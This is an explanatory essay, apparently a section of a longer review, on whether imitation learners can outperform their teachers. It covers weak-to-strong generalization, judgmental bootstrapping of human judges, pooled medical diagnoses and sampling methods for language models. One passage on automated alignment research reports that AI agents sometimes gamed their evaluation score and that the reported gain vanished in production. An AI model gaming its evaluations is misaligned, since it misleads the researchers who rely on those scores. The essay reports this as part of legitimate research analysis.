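The students almost always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40 per cent when the teacher was only slightly weaker, and almost nothing when it was very weak. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered about 10 per cent.

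Averaging over a crowd can't explain these gains, since each student had only one teacher. Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited data should copy its teacher exactly and recover nothing, so any gain must come from failing to copy the teacher. Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did. Changing the loss to reinforce the student's own confident answers, even against the teacher's label, reduced this agreement further. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, the change raised typical recovery on language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80.

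### Why disagreement with the teacher can be a gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove how much such a failure to copy is worth for numerical predictions:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

The errors are average squared distances from the truth, and the misfit is the average squared distance between the student's answers and the teacher's.

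Suppose a teacher sees two photographs of the same 10-pound parcel and guesses 13 pounds for one and 9 for the other. The student's features show that the parcel is the same, so the student must give one answer for both, and the closest fit to the labels is 11. The teacher's average squared error is 5, the student's is 1, and the misfit between them is 4. If the teacher had guessed 12 both times, the student would also have answered 12, with no misfit and no improvement on the teacher.

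The theorem's two main assumptions are that the set of rules the student can learn is convex and that it contains the true rule. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The set of all weighted sums of a fixed list of features is one example. The student picks the rule in the set closest to the teacher. Because the set is convex, the lines from the student to the teacher and from the student to the truth meet at a right angle or a wider one. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the theorem.

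If the student's features are poor, disagreeing with the teacher makes the student less accurate. Suppose the photographs show two different parcels that weigh 13 and 9 pounds, and the teacher is right about both. A student that can't tell them apart answers 11 for each, so its error exceeds the teacher's by the full misfit between their answers. Charikar and colleagues observed this when they swapped the roles of their strong and weak models.

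In their artificial tasks, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit, but the match was looser on real data. For one property of molecules, the formula put the best student's error at no more than 0.90, but the actual error was 1.07, presumably because the student's features couldn't express the truth exactly. Subtracting misfit from the teacher's error still identified the best of eight students. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to classification with the cross-entropy loss. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a version that does not need a convex set.

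Limited data, like better features, can keep a student from copying its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with exactly the teacher's capacity and training method. This student cannot reproduce the teacher exactly if it sees only a limited number of labelled examples.

### What the student already knows

In the parcel example, the student already knew that the two photographs showed the same thing. Pretraining supplies this kind of knowledge. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) models a student that has already learned a hard skill useful in many subjects, while the teacher knows only an easier, specialized part of the task. The student learns the specialized part from imperfect labels and keeps the hard skill, which the teacher lacks. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and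 Suzuki (2026) prove a related result in which a specialized teacher's labels bring out the student's matching knowledge without erasing the rest.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) tested hundreds of language-model checkpoints, versions saved at different stages of pretraining. The ability to outperform a weak teacher was missing at first and appeared abruptly as pretraining went on.

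GPT-4 had read a vast amount of text by people who were far better at these tasks than its teacher, and Burns and colleagues think it very likely that the text included science questions much like those in one of their tests. A student that beats its teacher may therefore only be catching up with the people who wrote its earlier training text, which makes it much harder to tell from these results whether imitators can beat their demonstrators.

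One of their experiments avoids most of this problem because the students were image models that had seen no labels in pretraining. The teacher, an older network called AlexNet, labelled 56.6 per cent of the pictures correctly. The better student reached 64.2 per cent, against a ceiling of 74.9. It had already learned which pictures are alike, and it learned what to call them from the teacher's labels.

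### When the student copies the mistakes

Students can learn their teachers' errors if they train for too long. When the teacher was much weaker, Burns and colleagues often saw the student's accuracy rise and then fall during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy, measured against the correct answers, would have recovered another 15 points of the gap on language tasks. Stopping when the student agreed most with the teacher's labels gained only about 5 of those points. Toner and Storkey proved that stopping at peak agreement selects the most accurate version of the student when label errors are spread evenly, so the smaller gain suggests that the teachers' errors were unevenly spread.

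Having too few labels or too many can hurt a student's accuracy. In a small artificial task in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student with 75 labels memorized them and stayed near its teacher's accuracy. With 2,000 labels, it did better than the teacher. With 20,000, it did better early on but got worse as training continued.

More data can't remove a bias in the labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, a student trained on biased labels does not converge on the truth. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trace the student's shortfall to what it could have learned but its teacher could not. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows that, in a linear model, the student filters out the teacher's random variation but is limited by gaps in what the teacher can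 represent. To agree with the teacher, the student discards things it could have learned.

The gain can be large when the student can filter out most of the teacher's errors. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that in one simple type of network the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. The most accurate teacher may not produce the best student. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so two equally accurate teachers can produce students of very different quality.

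On real language models, the usual methods still fail to close much of the gap. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days on four of the most promising earlier methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap between two small open models. AI agents then worked on the problem for five more days and recovered 97 per cent. The agents could use an evaluation server to choose methods by how well the students scored, information that a pure imitator never gets. Anthropic reports that the agents sometimes gamed the score in unexpected ways. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain vanished in production.

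### How far artificial errors resemble human ones

Burns and colleagues also compared different kinds of error while holding label accuracy fixed. They first built teachers that used only some of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce every mistake. These students hardly improved on their teachers. They then took correct labels and flipped some at random until the labels were exactly as accurate as the teachers. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels themselves. Finally, they added random flips to the labels from one of the original teachers. The students roughly matched that teacher's accuracy before the flips, so they had removed the random errors but kept the teacher's own.

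Experiments with artificial noise show that a model can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on, and how much data this takes. But the researchers chose the errors, so we can't use the results to estimate how much of human error is random. In the experiments of Rolnick and colleagues, the chance of each wrong label depended on the true class but not on the particular picture. A doctor who overlooks a faint microaneurysm makes a mistake that does depend on the picture, and a network trained on the doctor's labels can learn to make the same mistake.

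Human errors may also be easier for a language model to copy than a small model's errors. Pretraining on human text gives a model much practice at predicting what people say, including when they are wrong, but little at predicting the output of a small model like GPT-2. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding to each question a sentence that gave away the teacher's answer. This made copying the teacher trivial, and the students recovered 0.2 per cent of the gap instead of about 20 per cent.

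Some human error does behave like the artificial kind. The doctors who graded the same scan twice changed their minds about 29 per cent of the time, which a fixed misconception can't explain. Averaging many grades can remove this inconsistency, but not mistakes that everyone makes, such as reading dust on a lens as disease. Finding out how common these shared mistakes are requires comparing many people's answers with known correct ones.

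## Studies of human judges: formulas that beat the person they copy

The doctors who changed their grades on a second look showed a kind of inconsistency that psychologists had studied for decades. In the 1960s, researchers in several fields found that they could remove much of it from a person's decisions without knowing which decisions were right. They fitted a simple formula to the person's past decisions, then used it to make the next ones. This method is called judgmental bootstrapping, after the idea of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps. The formula only imitates the person, because researchers fit it to the person's decisions and never to their outcomes.

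Suppose a psychologist reads the test scores of several hundred patients and rates how likely each one is to be psychotic. Linear regression finds the weights that bring

predicted rating = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_k x_k

as close as possible to her ratings, where each x is one of the scores. If she gives one patient a 4 on Monday and another patient with identical scores a 6 on Friday, the formula gives them both the same rating. This removes the effects of boredom, tiredness and distraction. It also removes any real insight that a weighted sum can't express, such as a pair of scores that matter only when both are high.

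The formula keeps the person's systematic mistakes. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes an early example from 1917, when experts rated ears of corn in spring to predict the size of the crop. A formula fitted to their ratings of 500 ears matched the experts closely but had little correlation with the actual yield. Both the experts and the formula gave too much weight to the length of the ear.

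### When the formula beats the judge

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, worked out when the formula should be more accurate than the person. He measured accuracy by the correlation between ratings and the truth, which is 0 for useless ratings and 1 for perfect ones. His derivation starts from the "lens model", an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into parts using four quantities:

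- R_e is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum of the scores, fitted to the truth.
- R_s is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the formula fitted to them.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas, so it is high when the judge weights the scores sensibly.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge notices something real that a weighted sum misses.

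The judge's accuracy is then

G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²).

The formula follows its own weights perfectly, so for the formula R_s is 1 and the second term disappears. Its accuracy is simply G·R_e. Subtracting one from the other shows that the formula beats the judge when

G·R_e·(1 − R_s) > C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²).

The left side is what the judge loses by departing from her own weights, and the right side is what she gains from insight that the formula lacks. If a weighted sum of the scores predicts the truth perfectly, the right side is zero, and the formula beats any judge who is better than chance but not perfectly consistent. The theorem by Charikar and colleagues about strong students and weak teachers is similar in that a student that can express the truth gains by not copying the teacher exactly.

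### Twenty-nine psychologists and 861 patients

Goldberg tested this on data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from seven hospitals and clinics. The 861 patients all had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, and each had taken the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that produces 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only the scores and rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Clinicians believed the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among the scores, so a weighted sum should have been a poor substitute for their judgement.

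For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The left side of the condition is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 = 0.072, and the right side is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.046. The formula should therefore be more accurate than the psychologist by about 0.03, which is what Goldberg found.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best possible weighted sum, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |
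| Most accurate formula copied from a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Formula copied from that average | 0.33 |
| Typical formula copied from a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it copied in 86 per cent of cases. When Goldberg fitted each formula to only a tenth of the patients and compared it with the psychologist on the rest, the formula was still more accurate 72 per cent of the time.

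The condition did not hold in one group of 181 patients, where its left side was about 0.03 and its right side about 0.10. The typical psychologist weighted the scores badly there but picked up more information that a weighted sum missed. The psychologists beat their formulas, 0.20 to 0.13.

Averaging the judgments of all 29 psychologists gave a score of 0.35, well above the typical psychologist but below the best one. Using a formula to remove the noise from a single good psychologist's judgments worked better. The formula copied from the best psychologist scored about 0.42. The top score, 0.43, came from a formula copied from the third-ranked psychologist, who had scored 0.36. Only these two formulas clearly beat the best psychologist, and a formula copied from a typical psychologist still did much worse than the best human.

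Leftover noise does not explain why the average fell short, because averaging the predictions of all 29 formulas, which contain no day-to-day inconsistency, gave only 0.33. The individual psychologists ranged from 0.14 to 0.39, and an equal average includes the poor weights of the worst along with the good weights of the best.

Copying the best psychologist requires knowing who that is, and Goldberg found no reliable way to tell without the diagnoses. The most consistent psychologists were no more accurate than the others. Formulas copied from people who agreed closely with the group did about as well as the group, while those copied from people who disagreed with it did either much better or much worse. The figures of 0.39 and 0.43 are also slightly inflated by luck, because Goldberg chose the best performers using the same patients on whom he scored them.

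### How much of the gain comes from copying

If the formula works by recovering a judge's good policy from noisy behaviour, the judge's weights should be better than arbitrary ones. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a test of this. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan put all the cues on a common scale and decided only whether each should count for or against the outcome. They drew the sizes of the weights at random, ten thousand times for each task, and also tried giving every cue the same weight.

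| Task | Typical judge | Judge's formula | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Success in graduate school, judged by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
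| Value of artificial shapes | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights roughly matched or beat the judges' own weights in every task except the last, and equal weights always did better. Most of the improvement over the judges therefore came from adding up the right cues consistently. The judges' weights contributed little, and in the admissions task they seem to have made the predictions worse.

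The admissions figures come from the psychology department at the University of Oregon, where staff later rated how well the students had done. The cues were a student's test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous college. Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to measure the committee's accuracy because its rating scale had changed, so the figure of 0.19 is rough.

The sizes of the weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to give similar results. If x and y are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount, x + 2y and 2x + y have a correlation of 0.8. Reversing the sign of a weight makes predictions far worse. Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing which cues to look for and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, but bad at combining them.

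The strongest evidence that formulas can beat the best human judge comes from the Illinois study by Wiggins and Kohen, in which 98 graduate students predicted other students' grades. Armstrong reports that every formula beat the student it copied, and that most also beat both the best of the 98 students and their combined forecast. But formulas with random weights scored 0.51, against 0.50 for the typical formula copied from a student. A list of cues with plus and minus signs would therefore have supplied almost everything the students did.

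A formula can beat the person it copies partly because a weighted sum happens to suit the task, which is a fact about the formula rather than the person. In Cunningham's list of mechanisms, this would be a better prior as well as a reduction in noise.

### Where the gain disappears

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 task settings in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgements. (The version published in 2008 covers 249 settings.) On average, people's judgements correlated 0.55 with the truth, and the formulas copied from them correlated 0.64. The 0.64 figure is an estimate, G·R_e, and does not come from testing the formulas on new cases.

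The average gain was 0.11 for novices, 0.05 for people with some training and 0.01 for experts. It was also smaller when judges were already consistent, when the cues predicted the outcome poorly and when judges used information that a weighted sum leaves out. Gains were smaller when people had to find or assess the cues themselves instead of receiving them as numbers. Most settings were laboratory tasks, and many had only two or three cues.

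*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) focused more on real decisions and excluded studies in which judges received feedback as they went along. Across 52 tasks, the formulas' average gain over the judges was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, though the margin of error for experts included zero. In 10 of the tasks, the formula was no better than the person.

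However, the difference between novices and experts may not be real. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error and similar distortions, using a slightly smaller set of tasks, the experts gained more than the novices. Only one of the studies compared novices and experts on the same tasks. In that study, of weather forecasting, the gain was zero for all four temperature and rainfall forecasts. Forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, which gives them an unusually good chance to correct their own errors.

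A formula also gains nothing when the judge has no skill to copy. Dawes describes a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded various features and rated the overall severity. Their ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived. Kaufmann and Wittmann put the gain from copying these doctors at −0.01. The features the doctors recorded predicted survival only when researchers fitted the formula's weights to survival times instead of the doctors' ratings.

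Consistency can hurt if the rule is wrong. Armstrong found that formulas beat experts in eight of eleven comparisons, tied in two and lost in one. The loss came from a study of the Israeli military, in which 116 interviewers rated conscripts' chances of success and researchers counted disciplinary offences over the next three years. The interviewers' ratings had a correlation of 0.230 with the outcome, compared with 0.216 for the formulas. The interviewers favoured independent-minded conscripts, and the formulas applied this preference every time, although there is no obvious reason why independence should prevent disciplinary trouble.

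How researchers prepare the cues can also decide the result. In a study by Libby that Dawes discusses, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which companies would go bankrupt. Libby found that 77 per cent of the officers beat their formulas. Goldberg noticed that a few extreme values were distorting the ratios, so he rescaled the ratios and fitted the formulas again. After that, 72 per cent of the formulas beat the officers.

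Most of these comparisons test a formula against the person it copied, who is usually easier to beat than the best of many judges.

### Pooling doctors' diagnoses

A 2016 study by Ralf Kurvers and colleagues, summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*, tested whether a group of doctors can beat its best member. It used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. The researchers combined the doctors' independent diagnoses either by majority vote or by taking the most confident doctor's diagnosis. The group beat its best member only when the doctors were about equally accurate. When their accuracy differed too much, the best doctor alone did better. This held for groups of different sizes and for best doctors with different levels of accuracy.

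The jury theorem's assumptions give a rough idea of how similar in accuracy the doctors must be for a majority vote to beat the best of them. Suppose three doctors make mistakes independently, and two are equally accurate while the third is better. The majority beats the best doctor only if the best doctor's odds of being right are less than the square of the odds for each of the others. If the other two are right 80 per cent of the time, their odds are 4 to 1, so the best doctor's odds must be below 16 to 1, or an accuracy of 94 per cent. If the other two are right 60 per cent of the time, the best doctor's accuracy must be below 69 per cent. Real doctors share some mistakes, so the limits in practice are probably tighter.

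*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (2018) also found, for X-rays and MRI scans of the lower back, that groups did better than any of their members when the raters were similarly accurate, but worse than their best member when accuracy differed widely. Goldberg's psychologists fit this pattern, since their accuracy varied widely and their averaged judgments were less accurate than those of the best psychologist.

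Other results sound more favourable because they use an easier comparison. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found that the pooled diagnoses of as few as two doctors were more accurate than those of individual doctors, and that groups of non-specialists beat individual specialists. That matters to a patient who would otherwise see one doctor, but it doesn't show that the groups beat the best specialist. However, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, reported that pooled readings of mammograms outperformed the best radiologist.

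### From formulas to generative models

These studies show in real people the gain that the proofs predict for a single noisy demonstrator. Regression removes a judge's inconsistency because it predicts the judge's average rating for each set of scores. A language model trained on the same ratings would also learn how they vary, so it would need a low temperature, or an average over many samples, to get the same benefit.

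A language model is also far more flexible than a weighted sum. With enough data, it could keep the insights that Goldberg's formulas left out, but it could also memorise more of the noise. The formulas had only 11 weights to fit, so data from as few as 86 patients was enough.

In most of these studies, someone had already reduced each case to a short list of numbers. If Dawes is right that people's skill lies in choosing and coding the cues, humans had done the hardest part before anyone applied the formula. A language model starts with raw text and has to learn which parts of it matter.

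Many of the outcomes also rose or fell fairly steadily with each cue, which is why simple addition worked so well. By contrast, the best move in a chess position is not a weighted sum of a few features. Each decision was also separate. Misjudging one patient did not change which patient a psychologist saw next, whereas a move in chess affects the positions that follow.

The problem of unequal judges also applies to generative models. A model trained on everybody's output has no record of outcomes with which to identify the more reliable people, just as Goldberg could not identify his best psychologist without the diagnoses. The model can favour the better demonstrators only if something in the data distinguishes them, such as specialists writing mostly about their own subjects.

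## Language models: how much of their advantage comes from imitation

AI systems of 2026 outperform the best humans at some programming and mathematics tasks. At the 2025 finals of the ICPC, the leading programming contest for university students, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. By late 2026, AI systems had also solved famous mathematical problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

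These results don't show that imitation can beat top experts, because the systems that produced them also learned from rewards. Karan and Du note in *Reasoning with Sampling* that developers improve their leading reasoning models by reinforcement learning after pretraining. The effects of the two stages are hard to separate, since rewards can only reinforce attempts that the model makes, and its first attempts draw on what it learned from human text.

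Researchers can learn more about imitation from a base model, which has had only the first stage of training. They change how they sample from it without changing its parameters.

### Voting over a model's own answers

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. PaLM had learned to predict web pages, books, code and conversations, and it received no further training for the study. The researchers showed it eight worked solutions so that it would write out its reasoning. They then compared greedy decoding, which produces a single solution, with sampling 40 solutions and taking the most common final answer.

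On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised accuracy from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. On AQuA, a harder set, accuracy rose from 35.8 to 48.3 per cent. The gains were smaller on questions about everyday knowledge. On CommonsenseQA, for example, accuracy rose from 79.0 to 80.7 per cent. Weak models also gained less. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, went from 4.1 to 7.3 per cent on GSM8K.

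Voting over a language model's final answers helps even though greedy sampling is already a vote in the proofs about averaging. Those proofs treat each answer as a single output, whereas a language model can reach the same answer by many routes. Suppose a model reaches the right answer, 18, by three routes with a probability of 15 per cent each, and a wrong answer, 26, by one route with a probability of 30 per cent. Many other answers share the rest. Greedy sampling follows only one route and can easily end at 26. In a vote, 18 gets 45 per cent and wins. Voting over final answers is therefore closer to what the proofs describe than token-by-token greedy sampling is.

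Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave that solution, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1 per cent on GSM8K, no better than a plain count. The right answers stood out because more solutions led to them, and weighting didn't help because the model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities.

Adding more sampled answers to a plurality vote stops helping once accuracy levels off at the share of questions for which the model's most likely answer is correct. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) puts this point at a few dozen samples. It also cites earlier work by Brown and colleagues, who saw voting level off after several hundred. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to select it.

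A model often produces a right answer that isn't selected as its final answer. In *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026), the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the samples was higher than the accuracy of voting in every combination of model, test and method, typically by about 4 points.

Counting a model as successful if any of its many attempts is correct can also overstate its ability. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) found in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that models nearly always produced a correct answer at least once in 50 attempts. But several of their tests were multiple-choice or true-or-false, and 50 random guesses among four options would almost certainly include the right one.

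### Sharpening whole solutions

Karan and Du tried to get the benefit in a single answer. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete solution to a power, usually 4, and rescales the results so they sum to 1. In the earlier chess example, where 45 per cent of players choose e4, 30 per cent Nf3 and 25 per cent Nc3, power sampling would produce e4 77 per cent of the time. A temperature of 0.25, applied one character at a time, would produce e4 only 31 per cent of the time, because both knight moves start with N, giving that letter a 55 per cent probability before the temperature is applied.

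Nobody can list every possible solution to a mathematics problem, so the method approximates. It writes a stretch of text, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. It then chooses between the two versions, usually keeping the one to which the model assigns the higher probability, and repeats. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The table shows results for two seven-billion-parameter base models from the Chinese company Alibaba. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, HumanEval contains short programming tasks, and GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. For the last column, researchers trained the same models with rewards for correct answers to other competition problems.

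| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
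| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

On MATH500, power sampling closed about 87 per cent of the gap between ordinary sampling and reward training for each of two models. Low temperature alone closed 67 per cent of the gap for one model and 54 per cent for the other. On programming, which the reward training hadn't covered, power sampling outperformed the reward-trained models.

For these small models, most of what reward training added was already available in the base model. Karan and Du also counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts was correct, and by this measure the base model overtook the reward-trained one when there were many attempts. The later paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling* cites several studies suggesting that reward training mostly concentrates a model on reasoning it could already produce.

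This may not hold for the systems that solved open problems, because the reward training in the table used only one set of competition problems and models far smaller than the leading ones. Longer training could teach a model things that no amount of sampling would have found before training.

### Why likely solutions tend to be better

Huang and colleagues ask how a model can improve without outside feedback, when it can't gain any information that wasn't already in its parameters. They suggest that self-improvement makes hidden knowledge easier to reach. Calculating how probable a given solution is takes little computation, but finding the most probable of all possible solutions can be intractable. A model may therefore rate a good solution highly and still rarely produce it. They call shifting a model towards the responses it rates highly "sharpening".

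To test this, Huang and colleagues drew up to 50 responses to each question and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This beat ordinary sampling for every model and task, but it beat greedy sampling in only some cases, and majority voting generally improved results more. Most of the improvement came within the first 10 or 20 responses. They then fine-tuned models on the responses they had kept, so that a single response would be as good as the best of many. One small model's accuracy rose by 19 per cent relative to greedy sampling on competition mathematics, but by only 2 per cent on grade-school problems. Most of the models had already been instruction-tuned, so these results are weaker evidence about imitation than those for PaLM.

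Later work casts doubt on the idea that the most probable text is the best text. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) compared power sampling with a much simpler method that writes 16 solutions in parallel and, every 64 tokens, continues only the four most probable. For power sampling, it used *Power-SMC* (2026), a version up to 17.6 times faster than the original. With the base model Qwen2.5-7B, Power-SMC scored 70.6 per cent on MATH500 and the simpler method scored 70.0. On GPQA, no method raised the base model's score by more than about 4 points.

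Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the sharpened probabilities more exactly. The base model ended up giving very short answers. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so a short bad answer can be more probable than a long good one. The approximate methods avoid this partly because they never fully match the sharpened probabilities. An instruction-tuned version of the same model kept its answers at a reasonable length, and its score on MATH500 rose from 75.4 per cent at low temperature to 78.4 per cent.

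Sharpening can make voting less accurate. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) compared voting after power sampling with an ordinary vote among eight answers. Scores fell with power sampling in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 points. This can happen because power sampling concentrates probability on the most probable individual routes, so an answer reached by several less probable routes can lose the vote. In the example with 18 and 26, raising each route's probability to the fourth power makes the single route to 26 more than five times as probable as the three routes to 18 combined.

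### Better than which people?

These gains are measured against the same model under ordinary sampling, which is a poor stand-in for the people who wrote the training text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote about 600 tokens per solution. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the argument, 45 per cent of solutions would go wrong. A low temperature removes many of these errors, but most of them come from the model itself and are ones no mathematician would have made. The chess networks that never learned from human games improved at low temperatures for a similar reason.

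The baseline also varies between studies. Under ordinary sampling, the base model Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.8 per cent on MATH500 in Karan and Du's tests and 39.0 per cent in those of Talwar and colleagues, who cut answers off sooner. Both teams reached 70.6 per cent with power sampling, a gain of about 21 points for Karan and Du and 32 for Talwar and colleagues.

Cunningham cites a rough human comparison from the researchers who built the MATH test, from which MATH500 comes. A computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40 per cent, and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist scored 90 per cent. With power sampling, Qwen2.5-Math-7B falls between them at 74.8 per cent. It probably does better than most people whose writing it learned from, many of whom never write about mathematics, but these scores don't suggest that it does better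 than the best of them.

The same gap limits the one language experiment in the paper that introduced transcendence. Zhang and colleagues tested several models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, on SQuAD 2.0, which asks questions to be answered from Wikipedia passages. They counted exact matches and overlapping words, and had another language model judge whether differently worded answers meant the same thing. Scores improved as the temperature fell.

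This test supports the narrow claim that low temperatures help with language as well as chess. But Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the models with people, so it doesn't show transcendence. It would also be hard to say whom the models had to outperform, because they were trained on huge collections of text by unknown writers, and nobody had measured how well those writers answer questions about Wikipedia.

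### Guessing the next word

People and language models can compete directly at the task the models train on. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, built a game in which players read a web page one token at a time and guessed what came next. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 per cent of the time, while GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, was right 56 per cent. Even a model more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3 beat every player.

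Practice didn't help much. Seven people each made more than 500 guesses over about five hours, and they scored between 26 and 32 per cent. Unfamiliarity with tokens, which can be fragments of words, may explain part of the gap. The gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens, but they add that this filter also removes many rare names, which models predict unusually well.

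Pooling people's guesses doesn't seem to close the gap either. Shlegeris and colleagues cite a study by Goldstein and colleagues in which 50 people guessed the next word of a podcast. Their combined guess was right 28 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-2. On this task, a fairly small model passes both Cunningham's weak standard and the medium one, which is the error of people's average answer.

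In a second game, players saw two tokens, one real and one produced by a small version of GPT-2, and said how likely each was to be the real one. Shlegeris and colleagues used the answers to estimate how much probability people give to the token that actually comes next. People again did worse than GPT-2. This result is less reliable because overconfidence also worsened people's measured performance, players could choose among only 11 levels of probability, and some found the scoring hard to understand.

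GPT-2 wrote much less coherently than a person, so predicting text well and writing well are different skills. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to assign probability to every continuation that some author might have chosen, including names and facts it has never encountered. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have predicted text better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that they could still be bad at planning.

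The demonstrators were the people who wrote the web pages, and they knew what they were going to say. The guessers were other people, so the game shows that models predict a page's text better than people who didn't write it. It doesn't show that models write better than the pages' authors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can demand more ability than producing it did. Someone who writes "8633 = 89 × 97" can start with the two factors and multiply them, but a model is given 8633 first and has to find the factors. Likewise, scientists who report a measurement only have to copy it from their instruments, while a model has to predict how the experiment came out. Human ability therefore doesn't limit what the training task can reward.

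The argument is sound about what would lower the loss, but it doesn't establish what models learn. Factoring numbers would improve predictions on a tiny share of web text, and a model can get most of the available improvement from grammar, style and common facts. Even a model that had learned such a skill might not use it when asked a question, as in Cunningham's example of predicting where Venus will be.

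### Knowing a little of everyone's subject

The clearest advantage of language models over any one person is their breadth, an everyday example of skill selection. Cunningham observes that they answer questions about fish like an ichthyologist and questions about Ukraine like a Ukrainian. He quotes a blogger as saying, "When you ask ChatGPT a more intelligent question, you get a more intelligent answer."

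As in the example of the lawyer and the doctor, a model can get the highest score on a mixed test without beating any specialist in their own subject, and its lead grows with the number of subjects. Suppose each human candidate in a 50-subject exam scores 95 per cent in their own subject and 30 per cent in the others, for an average of 31 per cent. A model that scores 80 per cent in every subject beats each candidate by about 49 points overall, even though some person outscores it in every subject.

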